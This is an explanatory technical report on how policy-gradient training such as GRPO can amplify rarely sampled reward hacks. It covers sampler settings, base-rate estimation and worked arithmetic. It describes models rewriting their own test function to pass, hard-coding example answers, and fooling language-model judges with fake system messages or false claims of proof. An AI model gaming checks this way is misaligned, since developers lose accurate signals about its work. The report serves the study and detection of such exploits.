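# How Rarely a Behavior Can Be Sampled and Still Be Amplified by Policy-Gradient Training

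## How policy-gradient training strengthens what a model already does

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring its actions, and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model can already write code and do arithmetic, though imperfectly. The training mostly changes how often the model does each of the things it can already do.

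Policy-gradient methods are the usual algorithms for this job. The "policy" is the system in training, here the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A policy-gradient method samples responses from that distribution, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so.

Policy-gradient training therefore cannot strengthen a behavior until the model produces it at least once. This matters most for exploits, also called reward hacks, which are behaviors that earn reward without doing the intended task. Suppose a model writes programs and a test function decides whether each one passes. The model might occasionally skip the problem and write its own version of the test function that always reports success. Developers would notice this before training if it happened in half of the attempts,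 but probably not if it happened once in ten thousand. Training may still sample the exploit and make it more frequent.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts for the same prompt differ because, at each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities.

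A grader then gives each rollout a numerical reward. In mathematics the grader is often a simple checker. In the training run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

The software next turns rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the reward expected for its prompt, so it can be negative. The step ends with the update, a small change to the weights that raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated model.

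The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that policy-gradient algorithms learn from recently generated samples and keep no store of old ones. A rare exploit sampled at step 12 therefore contributes only to that step's update. But if that update makes the exploit more probable, later steps will contain more instances of it, each of which can raise its probability further.

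Policy-gradient training can quickly amplify behaviors that start out merely uncommon. The run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used 1,024 rollouts per step, 8 for each of 128 prompts. Its 4-billion-parameter model answered 7% of training questions correctly at the first step and 41% at step 50, then leveled off a little above 50%. A starting rate of 7% is plenty, but a rate of one in ten thousand is harder to amplify, and the formula for the update shows why.

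### The policy-gradient rule

Training aims to raise the expected reward, J. The policy gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest:

∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a rollout, π(y | x) is the probability the model gives that rollout, and A is its advantage, or how much better than expected it scored. The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and E is an average over prompts and over rollouts sampled from the model itself. The formula multiplies the weight change that would make each rollout more probable by that rollout's advantage, then averages the results.

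For one prompt x, the expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible responses y, where R is the reward. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient is the sum of R · ∇π. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, this sum equals the average of R · ∇ log π, with each response weighted by its probability.

That average can't be computed exactly because there are far too many possible responses to enumerate, so practitioners average over the ones they have sampled (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*). In the exact sum, a response with probability 1 in 10,000 has weight 1 in 10,000. In an average over 256 sampled rollouts, the same response has weight 1 in 256 if it was sampled and no weight if it wasn't. The sampled average is unbiased, so the two calculations agree over enough steps. Real runs are short, though, and within one of them a rare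 behavior gets a few abrupt updates with long gaps between them.

The formula above uses the advantage in place of the raw reward from the derivation. The advantage subtracts the same number, called a baseline, from every reward for a prompt. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the weights are, so ∇ log π averages to zero. A good baseline also makes the sampled estimate much less noisy. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the ideal baseline is the expected reward for the prompt.

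### GRPO

Policy-gradient training has to estimate the expected reward for each prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method, does this by training a second model, typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute because it doesn't need this second model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, 64 in the original paper, and uses their average reward as the baseline. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes how strongly a rare success affects the update. We ignore that division for now.

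Suppose a group has 16 rollouts and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If one rollout passes by using the exploit and the other fifteen fail, the average reward is 1/16, so the exploit's advantage is 15/16 and each failure's is −1/16. If the other fifteen instead pass by doing the intended task, the average is 1 and every advantage is 0, so training does not reinforce the exploit. Training can therefore reinforce an exploit strongly on a hard prompt and not at all on an easy one, even though its reward is the same.

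(A purist will object that the baseline should not include the very rollout under judgment. Han and Hu show that including it only shrinks the update by a constant factor, 15/16 for a group of 16, which the learning rate absorbs.)

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. When an exploit earns reward, the update strengthens the reasoning that led to it, along with the variable names and everything else in the rollout.

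If a model were a lookup table with a separate adjustable score for each possible response, an update would change only the scores of the sampled responses, because the advantages within a group sum to zero. The probability of an unsampled exploit could still change, but only because the scores of the sampled responses had changed. In real language models, responses share weights, so reinforcing one can also raise the probability of a similar one that was not sampled, an effect called transfer.

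### From "never" to "rarely"

The best-known statement of what this means for AI safety is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues against the assumption that a system trained with reward will end up wanting reward. Turner describes reward as a signal that adjusts the network by strengthening whatever computation produced the rewarded action. For example, if someone presses a button each time a robot puts trash in the can, the presses strengthen the robot's habits of recognizing trash and carrying it off. The robot may even work out that pressing the button itself would trigger an update. But it has never acted on that thought, so no update has strengthened it, and the robot has no particular reason to press the button. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing result assume that the system tries everything, and Turner replies that a real system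 that did this would soon destroy itself.

In the comments under Turner's essay, Wei Dai suggested that if a small change to the agent would make it pursue reward, and thereby raise expected reward, training ought to push it that way. Quintin Pope answered that if the agent never explores in that direction, there is no gradient in that direction. Matthew Gray doubted this, arguing that if some parameter governs how hard the agent pursues reward, the gradient with respect to that parameter surely isn't zero. Oliver Sourbut said Gray would be right with unlimited exploration, but that when the gradient is estimated from samples, an untried action can't be reinforced except through generalization.

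The formula mostly resolves the dispute. Gray is right about the exact gradient, which has a term for every behavior with nonzero probability, and Pope is right about the estimate that a run computes from its samples. Gray's fallback argument remains, that the first time the agent does try harder for reward, "it will likely get hooked." The essay does not try to answer the quantitative questions of how long a run would take to sample that first attempt and whether one attempt is enough.

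The essay also offers little comfort once the thought does occur. Asked what happens if the AI hits the reward button by accident early in training, Turner replied that the button should be kept out of reach until the AI can model the effects of hitting it. Turner also said that starting from a pretrained language model changes the picture in ways the essay had not analyzed. The change is large, because a language model has read about students who copy the answer key and programmers who delete the failing test, so its chance of trying a given exploit is seldom exactly zero. The argument depends on how small that chance is.

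The base rate, written p0, is the probability before training that a rollout shows the behavior; p is the same probability during training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the base rate. They trained several open-weight Qwen models to produce one exact movie quotation, rewarding only the whole quotation. To raise the base rate, they also made copies of each model and fine-tuned them on the quotation before this training.

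| Model | Base rate, unmodified | After training | Base rate, raised by fine-tuning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The unmodified models differ in size as well as in base rate, so the left half of the table can't isolate the effect of rarity. The right half helps, since the same small models that stalled from below 1% succeeded once their base rates were higher. These results don't establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%, because the rest of the setup matters too. A base rate of about 3.5% was enough here, but in a second experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model that solved one competition problem 3.9% of the time reached only 10% when reward depended on the final answer alone. It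 reached 92% when a grader gave partial credit for intermediate steps.

The row for Qwen3-1.7B also shows why percentages are a poor scale for this subject. The quotation became about twenty times as common, but in percentages the change from 0.48% to 10% looks like failure, and Clay and colleagues count it as one. The natural scale for repeated multiplication is log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Each doubling of a small probability adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, and a probability of one half has log-odds of zero. On that scale the model went from −5.3 to −2.2, more than half the way to even odds. We can't tell from the end point whether it would have covered the rest in a longer run.

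### A running example

Suppose a run trains for 200 steps on 16 prompts per step, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The group size (K) is 16, the number of rollouts per step (N) is 256, and the whole run draws 51,200 rollouts. The model has an exploit available, such as the rewritten test function, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. This run is modest compared with the one in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where the 4-billion-parameter model had trained on about 471,000 rollouts by step 460, the checkpoint chosen for analysis.

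An exploit that appears in 1 in 10,000 rollouts has log-odds of −9.2. It becomes dominant, appearing in more than half of rollouts, once its log-odds have risen by more than 9.2, which takes a little over thirteen doublings of its odds. The run is large enough that the exploit will probably appear, but most steps will not contain it.

Whether a rare exploit takes over depends first on whether the sampler can produce it, since common settings cut off improbable tokens before the draw. If the sampler can, the next questions are how many times the exploit should appear in 51,200 rollouts and how well the base rate behind that estimate is known. It also matters how far each reinforced occurrence raises the exploit's log-odds (the push per occurrence, written g) and what in the training software caps that push. The remaining questions are how fast the exploit grows, whether honest solutions crowd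 it out before it starts to grow, and how far reinforcement on one prompt carries over to others. The arithmetic is different for training methods that keep only the successful rollouts and fine-tune on them. Any estimate built this way then has to be checked against actual runs, both those in which a rare exploit became dominant and those in which none did. Only after that is it possible to say how early a developer could catch the growth and how rare is too rare for amplification.

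## Whether the sampler can produce the behavior: temperature and top-p

How often an exploit appears in training depends partly on the sampler, the program that draws each token from the model's vocabulary. Developers can set the sampler to favor likelier tokens. With common settings, an exploit that would appear once in ten thousand rollouts under the model's own probabilities can become fifty times rarer or disappear.

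### Drawing a rollout

The sampler draws one token and appends it to the prompt. The model computes new token probabilities from the longer text, and the sampler draws again, until it draws an end marker or the rollout reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Most of these draws don't affect whether the model produces the exploit. A program of five hundred tokens may contain only a few forks, places where the next token determines whether the rollout turns toward the exploit. One fork might come right after the solution, where the model can either end the file or begin a second definition of the test function.

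The softmax function that produces the model's probabilities never outputs an exact zero, so even unrealistic continuations get some probability, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. If the sampler draws directly from this distribution (exact sampling), any exploit the model could write has some chance of appearing, though that chance may be hopelessly small.

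### Temperature

The temperature, T, controls how strongly the sampler favors likely tokens. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the likely tokens, and higher ones spread it out. At T = 0, by convention, the sampler always picks the most probable token.

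Temperature T raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, because the rescaling cancels. If a fork has two options and the odds of the exploit's token are 1 to 10,000, then at T = 0.7 they become (1/10,000)^(1/0.7), or about 1 to 520,000. The example run of 51,200 rollouts would then probably never contain the exploit. The table also covers an exploit that requires a 1-in-100 token at each of three forks.

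| Temperature | One fork at 1 in 10,000 | Three forks at 1 in 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 520,000 | 1 in 370 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

At T = 0.7, each fork at 1 in 100 becomes about 7.2 times rarer, so three of them together make the exploit about 370 times rarer. The reduction depends on the total rarity, not the number of forks. At every temperature, two forks at 1 in 100 have the same joint odds as one fork at 1 in 10,000.

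The effect of temperature depends on how many positions in the rollout can start the exploit. Suppose a base rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from a hundred positions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of starting it. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 shrinks each of those chances, and the total falls to about 1 in 3.7 million. The effect also depends on which tokens the exploit competes with. If the exploit has a single opening with probability 1 in 10,000, and its token competes with a hundred equally likely tokens instead of one dominant token, the same temperature reduces its rate far less, to about 1 in 72,000.

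Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. At T = 0.7, an exploit with log-odds of −9.2 moves to −13.2, while log-odds of zero stay at zero. A lower temperature therefore makes a rare exploit harder to sample early in the run, but the model's own log-odds still have to rise by 9.2 before the exploit becomes the more likely choice at that fork.

### Top-p and top-k

Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, whereas top-p and top-k sampling remove them. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the rest. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced this method, also called nucleus sampling, because text drawn from the full distribution was worse than human text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens.

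| Next token | Model's probability | After top-p 0.95 | After top-k 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.646 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.260 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| E | 0.0079 | 0 | 0.008 |
| F | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

The first three tokens have a combined probability of 0.96, so top-p 0.95 keeps only those three. If F is the token that starts the exploit, both settings remove it. An exploit that requires F then has probability zero, however many rollouts the run draws.

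Top-p 0.95 keeps a token whenever the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than 0.95. Any token with a probability above 0.05 therefore survives. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 survives only if it and the tokens ranked below it add up to more than 0.05, which requires more than 500 tokens because none of them is more likely than 1 in 10,000. That can happen at the start of a sentence, where thousands of words could come next, but rarely in the middle of a line of code.

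So top-p sampling can remove one exploit and keep another with the same base rate. If an exploit depends on a single token with probability 1 in 10,000, top-p 0.95 usually removes it. An exploit that needs four successive tokens at 10% each is equally rare, but top-p 0.95 keeps all four, and the rescaling makes the exploit slightly more common.

Truncation also leaves fewer places to branch off. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, examined rollouts that a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model produced on mathematics problems. At 60% of positions the top token alone exceeded the 0.95 threshold, so the sampler had only one token to choose from. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.)

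### How hard the limit is

Truncation sets the probability of individual tokens to zero at particular positions, but many different rollouts can usually carry out the same exploit. A program can redefine the test function, overwrite the file that contains it, or exit before any test runs, and there are many ways to write each of these. Truncation blocks only the rollouts that contain a token removed at that position. If those rollouts account for nine tenths of the exploit's probability, the sampled rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 100,000. But if reward requires one exact string, like the movie quotation in the experiments by Clay and colleagues, truncation can make the behavior impossible to sample.

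A token that top-p has removed can also return. Because responses share weights, reinforcing similar behavior on other prompts may raise the token's probability at a fork where the sampler has never drawn it. At a two-option fork, an exploit token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 re-enters the kept set under top-p 0.95 only when its probability passes 5%. Its log-odds must rise by about 6.3, more than two thirds of the way to becoming the more likely option, without the token ever being reinforced at that fork. Under top-p 0.99 the required rise is 4.6.

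When the token crosses the threshold, its sampled rate jumps from zero to about one in twenty. A developer who only counted exploits in the rollouts would get no warning, although the model's untruncated probabilities would show the token becoming more likely.

The kept set also changes throughout training, because the sampler recomputes it from the current weights. Training often sharpens the distribution, and the sampler then excludes tokens it allowed at the start. Wang and colleagues tracked this with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability and is zero when one token has all of it. In one of their 100-step runs on a 2-billion-parameter model, entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.07 nats. Under other settings, with the same sampler and starting model, it rose above 4 nats.

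Small numerical differences can also change which tokens are kept. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the kept set in the program that updates the weights, about 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside it. Such differences might let in a token close to the threshold, but they are unlikely to let in one with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

### When the sampler and the loss disagree

The learner, the program that updates the weights, may use the model's full distribution even when the sampler truncates it. The loss it minimizes is then computed from a different distribution than the one that generated the rollouts.

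This undermines the argument that subtracting a baseline from the rewards is harmless. That argument relies on ∇ log π averaging to zero, which is true only over tokens drawn from π itself. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an environment where every rollout earns a reward of 1. Training there should change nothing on average, but if the sampler differs from the learner, the average update pulls the model toward the sampler's distribution. They call this effect drift.

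The six-token distribution above shows how drift affects removed tokens. If every sampled token has an advantage of +1, the expected change in a token's logit (its raw score before softmax) is proportional to the sampler's probability minus the model's. Under top-p 0.95, this difference is +0.026 for A, and −0.032 and −0.0001 for the removed tokens D and F. Positive advantages thus push probability away from the removed tokens, and negative advantages push it toward them.

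GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, but this doesn't cancel the drift. Marek and Ryabinin point out that the expected advantage is positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake, so the model drifts toward the sampler in some places and away from it in others. Long responses also fail more often, so if each token has equal weight, the average advantage per token is usually negative.

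Wang and colleagues proved that, to first order, when the sampler is sharper than the model, adding a positive constant to the advantages lowers entropy and adding a negative one raises it. Their experiments used top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. Counting over-length responses as failures gave an average advantage per token of about −0.08, and entropy rose. Leaving those responses out of the loss gave an average of about +0.30, and entropy fell. Under exact sampling, the two rules gave nearly identical entropy curves.

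The rise could reinforce itself. In the runs that counted over-length responses as failures, accuracy on held-out problems fell from about 46% to 28% by step 25 and to zero by step 50. When the learner used the truncated distribution as well, accuracy reached 69% at step 100.

Drift is unlikely to bring back one particular exploit. The change in a removed token's logit is proportional to the token's own probability, so the logit of a token with probability 1 in 10,000 barely changes. The token can re-enter the kept set if the logits of the likely tokens fall, but then thousands of irrelevant tokens also become more probable, and the model may stop solving the task before the exploit is ever rewarded.

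The direct remedy is to give the learner the same truncated distribution as the sampler. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes doing this by replaying the sampler's mask, which sets the logits of removed tokens to minus infinity before the learner applies softmax. Wang and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to the correction Marek and Ryabinin propose for truncation, and that it removes the drift. With the correction in place, updates at a fork don't directly push its removed tokens up or down. Those tokens can be sampled again only if the kept tokens become less dominant or if changes to shared weights raise the removed tokens' logits.

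Another common remedy, importance weighting, multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampler's. It works poorly for truncation because no weight can restore a token that the sampler never draws. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 98% of the entropy difference between the two rules remained even with exact token-level weights.

Importance weighting can in principle correct a temperature mismatch, because a cooled sampler still gives every token some chance. But developers usually cap the weights, which matters most for rare tokens. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, sampled at T = 0.8, kept the learner at T = 1 and capped the weights at 2. When there are only two possible tokens, this cooling makes a 1-in-10,000 token ten times rarer, so a full correction would need a weight of about 10. With the cap, the token's expected reinforcement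 is at most about a fifth of what full correction would give.

The weights also depend on which probabilities the sampling software records. Pan notes that vLLM, a widely used sampling engine, by default records probabilities before applying the temperature, which would make the weights wrong without warning. In the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, users discussed worse training after an upgrade, and one reply pointed out that a recorded value had changed to include top-k and top-p filtering.

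### Settings in current training runs

Most open training software now uses exact sampling by default. Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers and found that 15 default to T = 1 with top-p off. The clearest exception is ROLL, which defaults to T = 0.95, top-p 0.7 and top-k 50 and does not correct for any of them. When one token has 70% of the probability, ROLL's sampler never samples any other token.

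A run does not always use the default setting. Megatron-LM's trainer leaves top-k unspecified, so the sampling engine takes it from the model's configuration file, which sets it to 20 for Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues list older versions of TRL, EasyR1 and the Unsloth notebooks that also truncated, using top-k 50, top-p 0.99 or min-p 0.1, which removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. Developers usually use top-p 0.95 with top-k 20 to evaluate a model, and may have trained it with different settings.

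Wang and colleagues counted 105 reports and recipes for actual training runs, excluding those they had sought out because the software truncated by default. Forty-six used no truncation and a learner that matched the sampling temperature, 7 truncated, 2 sampled at a temperature that the learner didn't apply, and 50 didn't disclose their sampler. Most technical reports on large models are in the last group, so the survey is weak evidence about the sampler in a typical commercial run.

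### Experiments that varied the sampler

A sampling temperature of T = 1 is the usual choice in research on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, according to *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026). Several teams have compared it with other temperatures, mostly to improve accuracy.

Low temperatures have often done worse than higher ones. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and puzzles. Early in training, rollouts at T = 0.6 led to instability and falling reward. Rollouts at T = 1.2 earned less reward at first but eventually earned more, and a high temperature was again better late in training. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a model trained at T = 0.6 also learned more slowly than one trained at T = 1.0.

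Raising the sampling temperature has limits. The *Technical Report* (2025) on fine-tuning models for the Q programming language suggests that temperatures up to 0.8 could help early exploration, while much higher ones harmed stability. Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature only delays entropy collapse, and they caution that the best temperature may depend on the model.

Pan's results show that moderately lowering the sampling temperature need not reduce accuracy. Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, sampling from an outdated copy of the weights. When Pan refreshed the copy every 96 steps, three runs at T = 1 ended between 86.0% and 86.4% accuracy, and three at T = 0.8 ended between 85.6% and 86.5%. With a refresh only every 192 steps, accuracy collapsed to between 47% and 61% in the runs at T = 1, but stayed near 85% when the sampler was cooled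 and the learner stayed at T = 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 was worse than 0.8 wherever Pan tried it, and lowering it without importance weights only delayed the collapse.

These experiments measured reward, accuracy and entropy, which are poor indicators of how often rare exploits occur. Pan's cooled and uncooled runs scored almost the same when the sampler was fresh, but an exploit token with a 1-in-10,000 chance in a choice between two tokens would have been ten times rarer in the cooled runs. By the arithmetic above, sampling at T = 1.2, which worked well for Liu and colleagues, would make the same token about 4.6 times as common as exact sampling does.

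Temperature may matter less late in training. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) sampled 64 answers per problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, before and after GRPO. Temperature strongly affected accuracy before training but barely affected it afterward, possibly because the trained model assigns so little probability to alternative answers that raising the temperature moderately seldom changes the outcome. In that case, raising the temperature late in a run would do little to recover an exploit that the model had stopped producing.

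Some developers use different temperatures within one rollout. *Thyme* (2025), which trains a model to manipulate images by writing code, samples reasoning at T = 1 and code at T = 0, because a single stray character can break a program. Under this scheme, a rollout cannot reach an exploit through an unlikely token in the code, but it can still reach one through the reasoning. If the sampled reasoning proposes rewriting the test function, code that does so may become the most probable continuation, and the T = 0 sampler will then write it every time.

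## Measuring the base rate and counting expected occurrences

A developer can estimate the base rate by sampling the model before training and counting how often the behavior appears. The samples should come from the sampler that the run will use, because temperature and top-p affect how often rare tokens appear. The output format and length limit should match too.

The base rate should be measured on the training prompts, not similar ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled several safety-trained chat models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by multiple orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples at temperature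 1.

The samples should also cover as many of the training prompts as possible. Suppose an exploit appears in a tenth of attempts at one of 1,000 training prompts and never at the others, so its average rate is 1 in 10,000. A developer who draws 100 samples on each of 100 random prompts will probably miss that prompt and see no exploits in 10,000 samples. Drawing 10 samples on each of the 1,000 prompts also uses 10,000 samples, but has a 65% chance of catching the exploit.

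Studies have used very different numbers of samples to measure the base rate. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) drew 1,024 samples on each of 992 programming problems, about a million in all. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) drew 16 samples on each of 250 mathematics problems for each starting model and difficulty level.

### Attempts and rewarded successes

The developer has to define an occurrence before counting. *Steering RL Training*, a study of exploits in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, used programming problems whose prompts mention that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code. The prompts don't say that the model can replace this function by defining its own version. *Steering RL Training* classifies each response by whether the code passes the real tests, whether the model wrote its own run_tests(), and whether the code passes that version.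 A response that passes only its own version is a successful hack.

Before training, the model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses. At 256 rollouts per step, that is one occurrence every four or five steps on average. But the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earn no reward for passing tests. If only a tenth of the attempts succeeded, the run would sample a success about once every 43 steps.

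A model may write a test function that accepts anything but earn full reward by solving the problem correctly. Deng and colleagues, who studied the same loophole, count such responses as hacks. They treat a run_tests() function as harmful if it passes a placeholder program, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, any reinforcement of the correct solution also reinforces the tampering. A developer should therefore record these responses separately from both failed attempts and successful hacks.

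A loose definition can also inflate the base rate. In Deng and colleagues' second environment, code earned full reward if it passed the example tests shown in the prompt. Many programs passed the examples but failed the hidden tests because of ordinary mistakes. Programs that clearly hard-coded the example answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate during training. Deng and colleagues therefore counted a program as a hack only if it passed every example and none of the other tests.

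If the grader is itself a language model, it may reward an exploit on some occasions and not on others. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with language models as judges, some of which accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded occurrences per step:

exposure = N · p · a

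Here a is the share of the pattern's occurrences that the judge accepts. In one run, a false claim to have proved the answer appeared in 1.40% of responses, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. A fake system message was more common, at 1.87%, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time. At 256 rollouts per step, the false claim started with 3.2 rewarded occurrences per step and the fake message with 1.4, and the false claim was the first to become common.

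### What zero or one sighting means

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 samples and never sees the exploit. The usual 95% confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then has zero width because the observed rate is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) notes that the formula breaks down in this case and gives the standard replacement, the rule of three. After n independent trials with no occurrences, the upper 95% confidence bound is approximately 3/n.

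If a behavior's true rate is p, the chance of not seeing it in n samples is (1−p)^n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1−p) is about −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 samples without a sighting, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1 in 3,300. Cook adds that we sometimes know in advance that a probability can't be zero, which is true of any exploit the model could write under exact sampling.

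A single sighting is also weak evidence of the base rate. The 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 expected sightings, so its ends differ by a factor of more than 200. The chance of at least one sighting is 2.5% at the lower end, and the chance of one or none is 2.5% at the upper end.

| Sightings in 10,000 samples | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | below 1 in 3,300 (one-sided) |
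| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540 |

Ten occurrences give an estimate of the base rate p that is accurate to within about a factor of two, which is usually enough. Observing ten takes about 10/p samples, or 100,000 if p is 1 in 10,000.

A published base rate may rest on very few occurrences. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. The rarest word tested was "Tuesday", with a base rate of 0.16%. All six base rates are multiples of 1/640, so the word probably appeared in just one of 640 stories. If so, the true rate could have been from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115.

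"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories after 100 training steps and was still climbing. Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is no rarity floor for hacks is stronger than the experiment supports. At 128 rollouts per step, a word with a base rate of 0.16% should appear about 20 times in 100 steps even if training never reinforces it. A word with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would have had an 88% chance of never appearing in the run.

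Ruling out an exploit by sampling takes many clean samples. The running example draws 51,200 rollouts, so the expected number of exploits is below one if the base rate is below 1 in 51,200. By the rule of three, establishing with 95% confidence that the base rate is that low takes 153,600 samples with no exploit, three times as many as the run will draw.

A weaker bound can be enough when a few occurrences do no harm. Lyu and colleagues saw no occurrences of the pattern in 4,000 samples, so they could bound its rate below 7.5 in 10,000 and its rewarded occurrences at 0.19 per step. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common. The bound was therefore a good reason to expect that the pattern would not take over in that setup, although the run could still have sampled it up to 58 times in 300 steps.

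### From a base rate to a number of occurrences

Three formulas turn a base rate into a forecast for a run of T steps with N rollouts each:

- expected occurrences per step: pN
- mean wait for the first occurrence: 1/(pN) steps
- chance of no occurrence in the whole run: (1−p)^(NT) ≈ exp(−pNT)

In the running example, p is 1 in 10,000, N is 256 and T is 200. The expected number of occurrences per step is 0.0256, so the exploit should appear about once every 39 steps, or about 5 times in the run. The chance that it never appears is exp(−5.12), or 0.6%.

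The wait for the first occurrence varies widely around its mean. Half of such runs would first sample the exploit by step 27, one in ten within the first four steps, and one in twenty only after step 117. The total number of occurrences would also vary, falling between two and nine in about 93% of runs.

The table gives the expected frequency for other base rates and run sizes. The percentage in parentheses is the chance that 200 steps contain no occurrence, shown where it is above 0.1%.

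| Base rate | 256 rollouts per step | 1,024 rollouts per step | 8,192 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.6 per step | 10 per step | 82 per step |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 3.9 steps | 1 per step | 8.2 per step |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 39 steps (0.6%) | 1 per 9.8 steps | 1 per 1.2 steps |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 390 steps (60%) | 1 per 98 steps (13%) | 1 per 12 steps |
| 1 in a million | 1 per 3,900 steps (95%) | 1 per 980 steps (81%) | 1 per 120 steps (19%) |

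An exploit with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 will probably never appear in the running example, but a run with 8,192 rollouts per step would sample it about 16 times. A developer who sees no exploit when testing a new environment in a small run has therefore learned little about whether a large run would sample one.

We can check the formulas against a run by Lyu and colleagues. Before training, 19 of their base model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns they tracked, a rate of about 1 in 9,200. In most of their experiments they raised this rate by fine-tuning the model on the patterns, but in this run they skipped that step. The run used 256 rollouts per step for 300 steps, so the formula predicts about 8 occurrences. There were 5, well within the range of chance, and none of the patterns became common.

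The formulas apply only while p stays at its starting value. Once training reinforces an occurrence, the growth of p depends on the size of each update. Training can also change p before the exploit first appears, for example by making the model more confident in its usual answers. The developer can keep the estimate current by counting occurrences in the training rollouts, which provide N more samples at each step without any extra generation.

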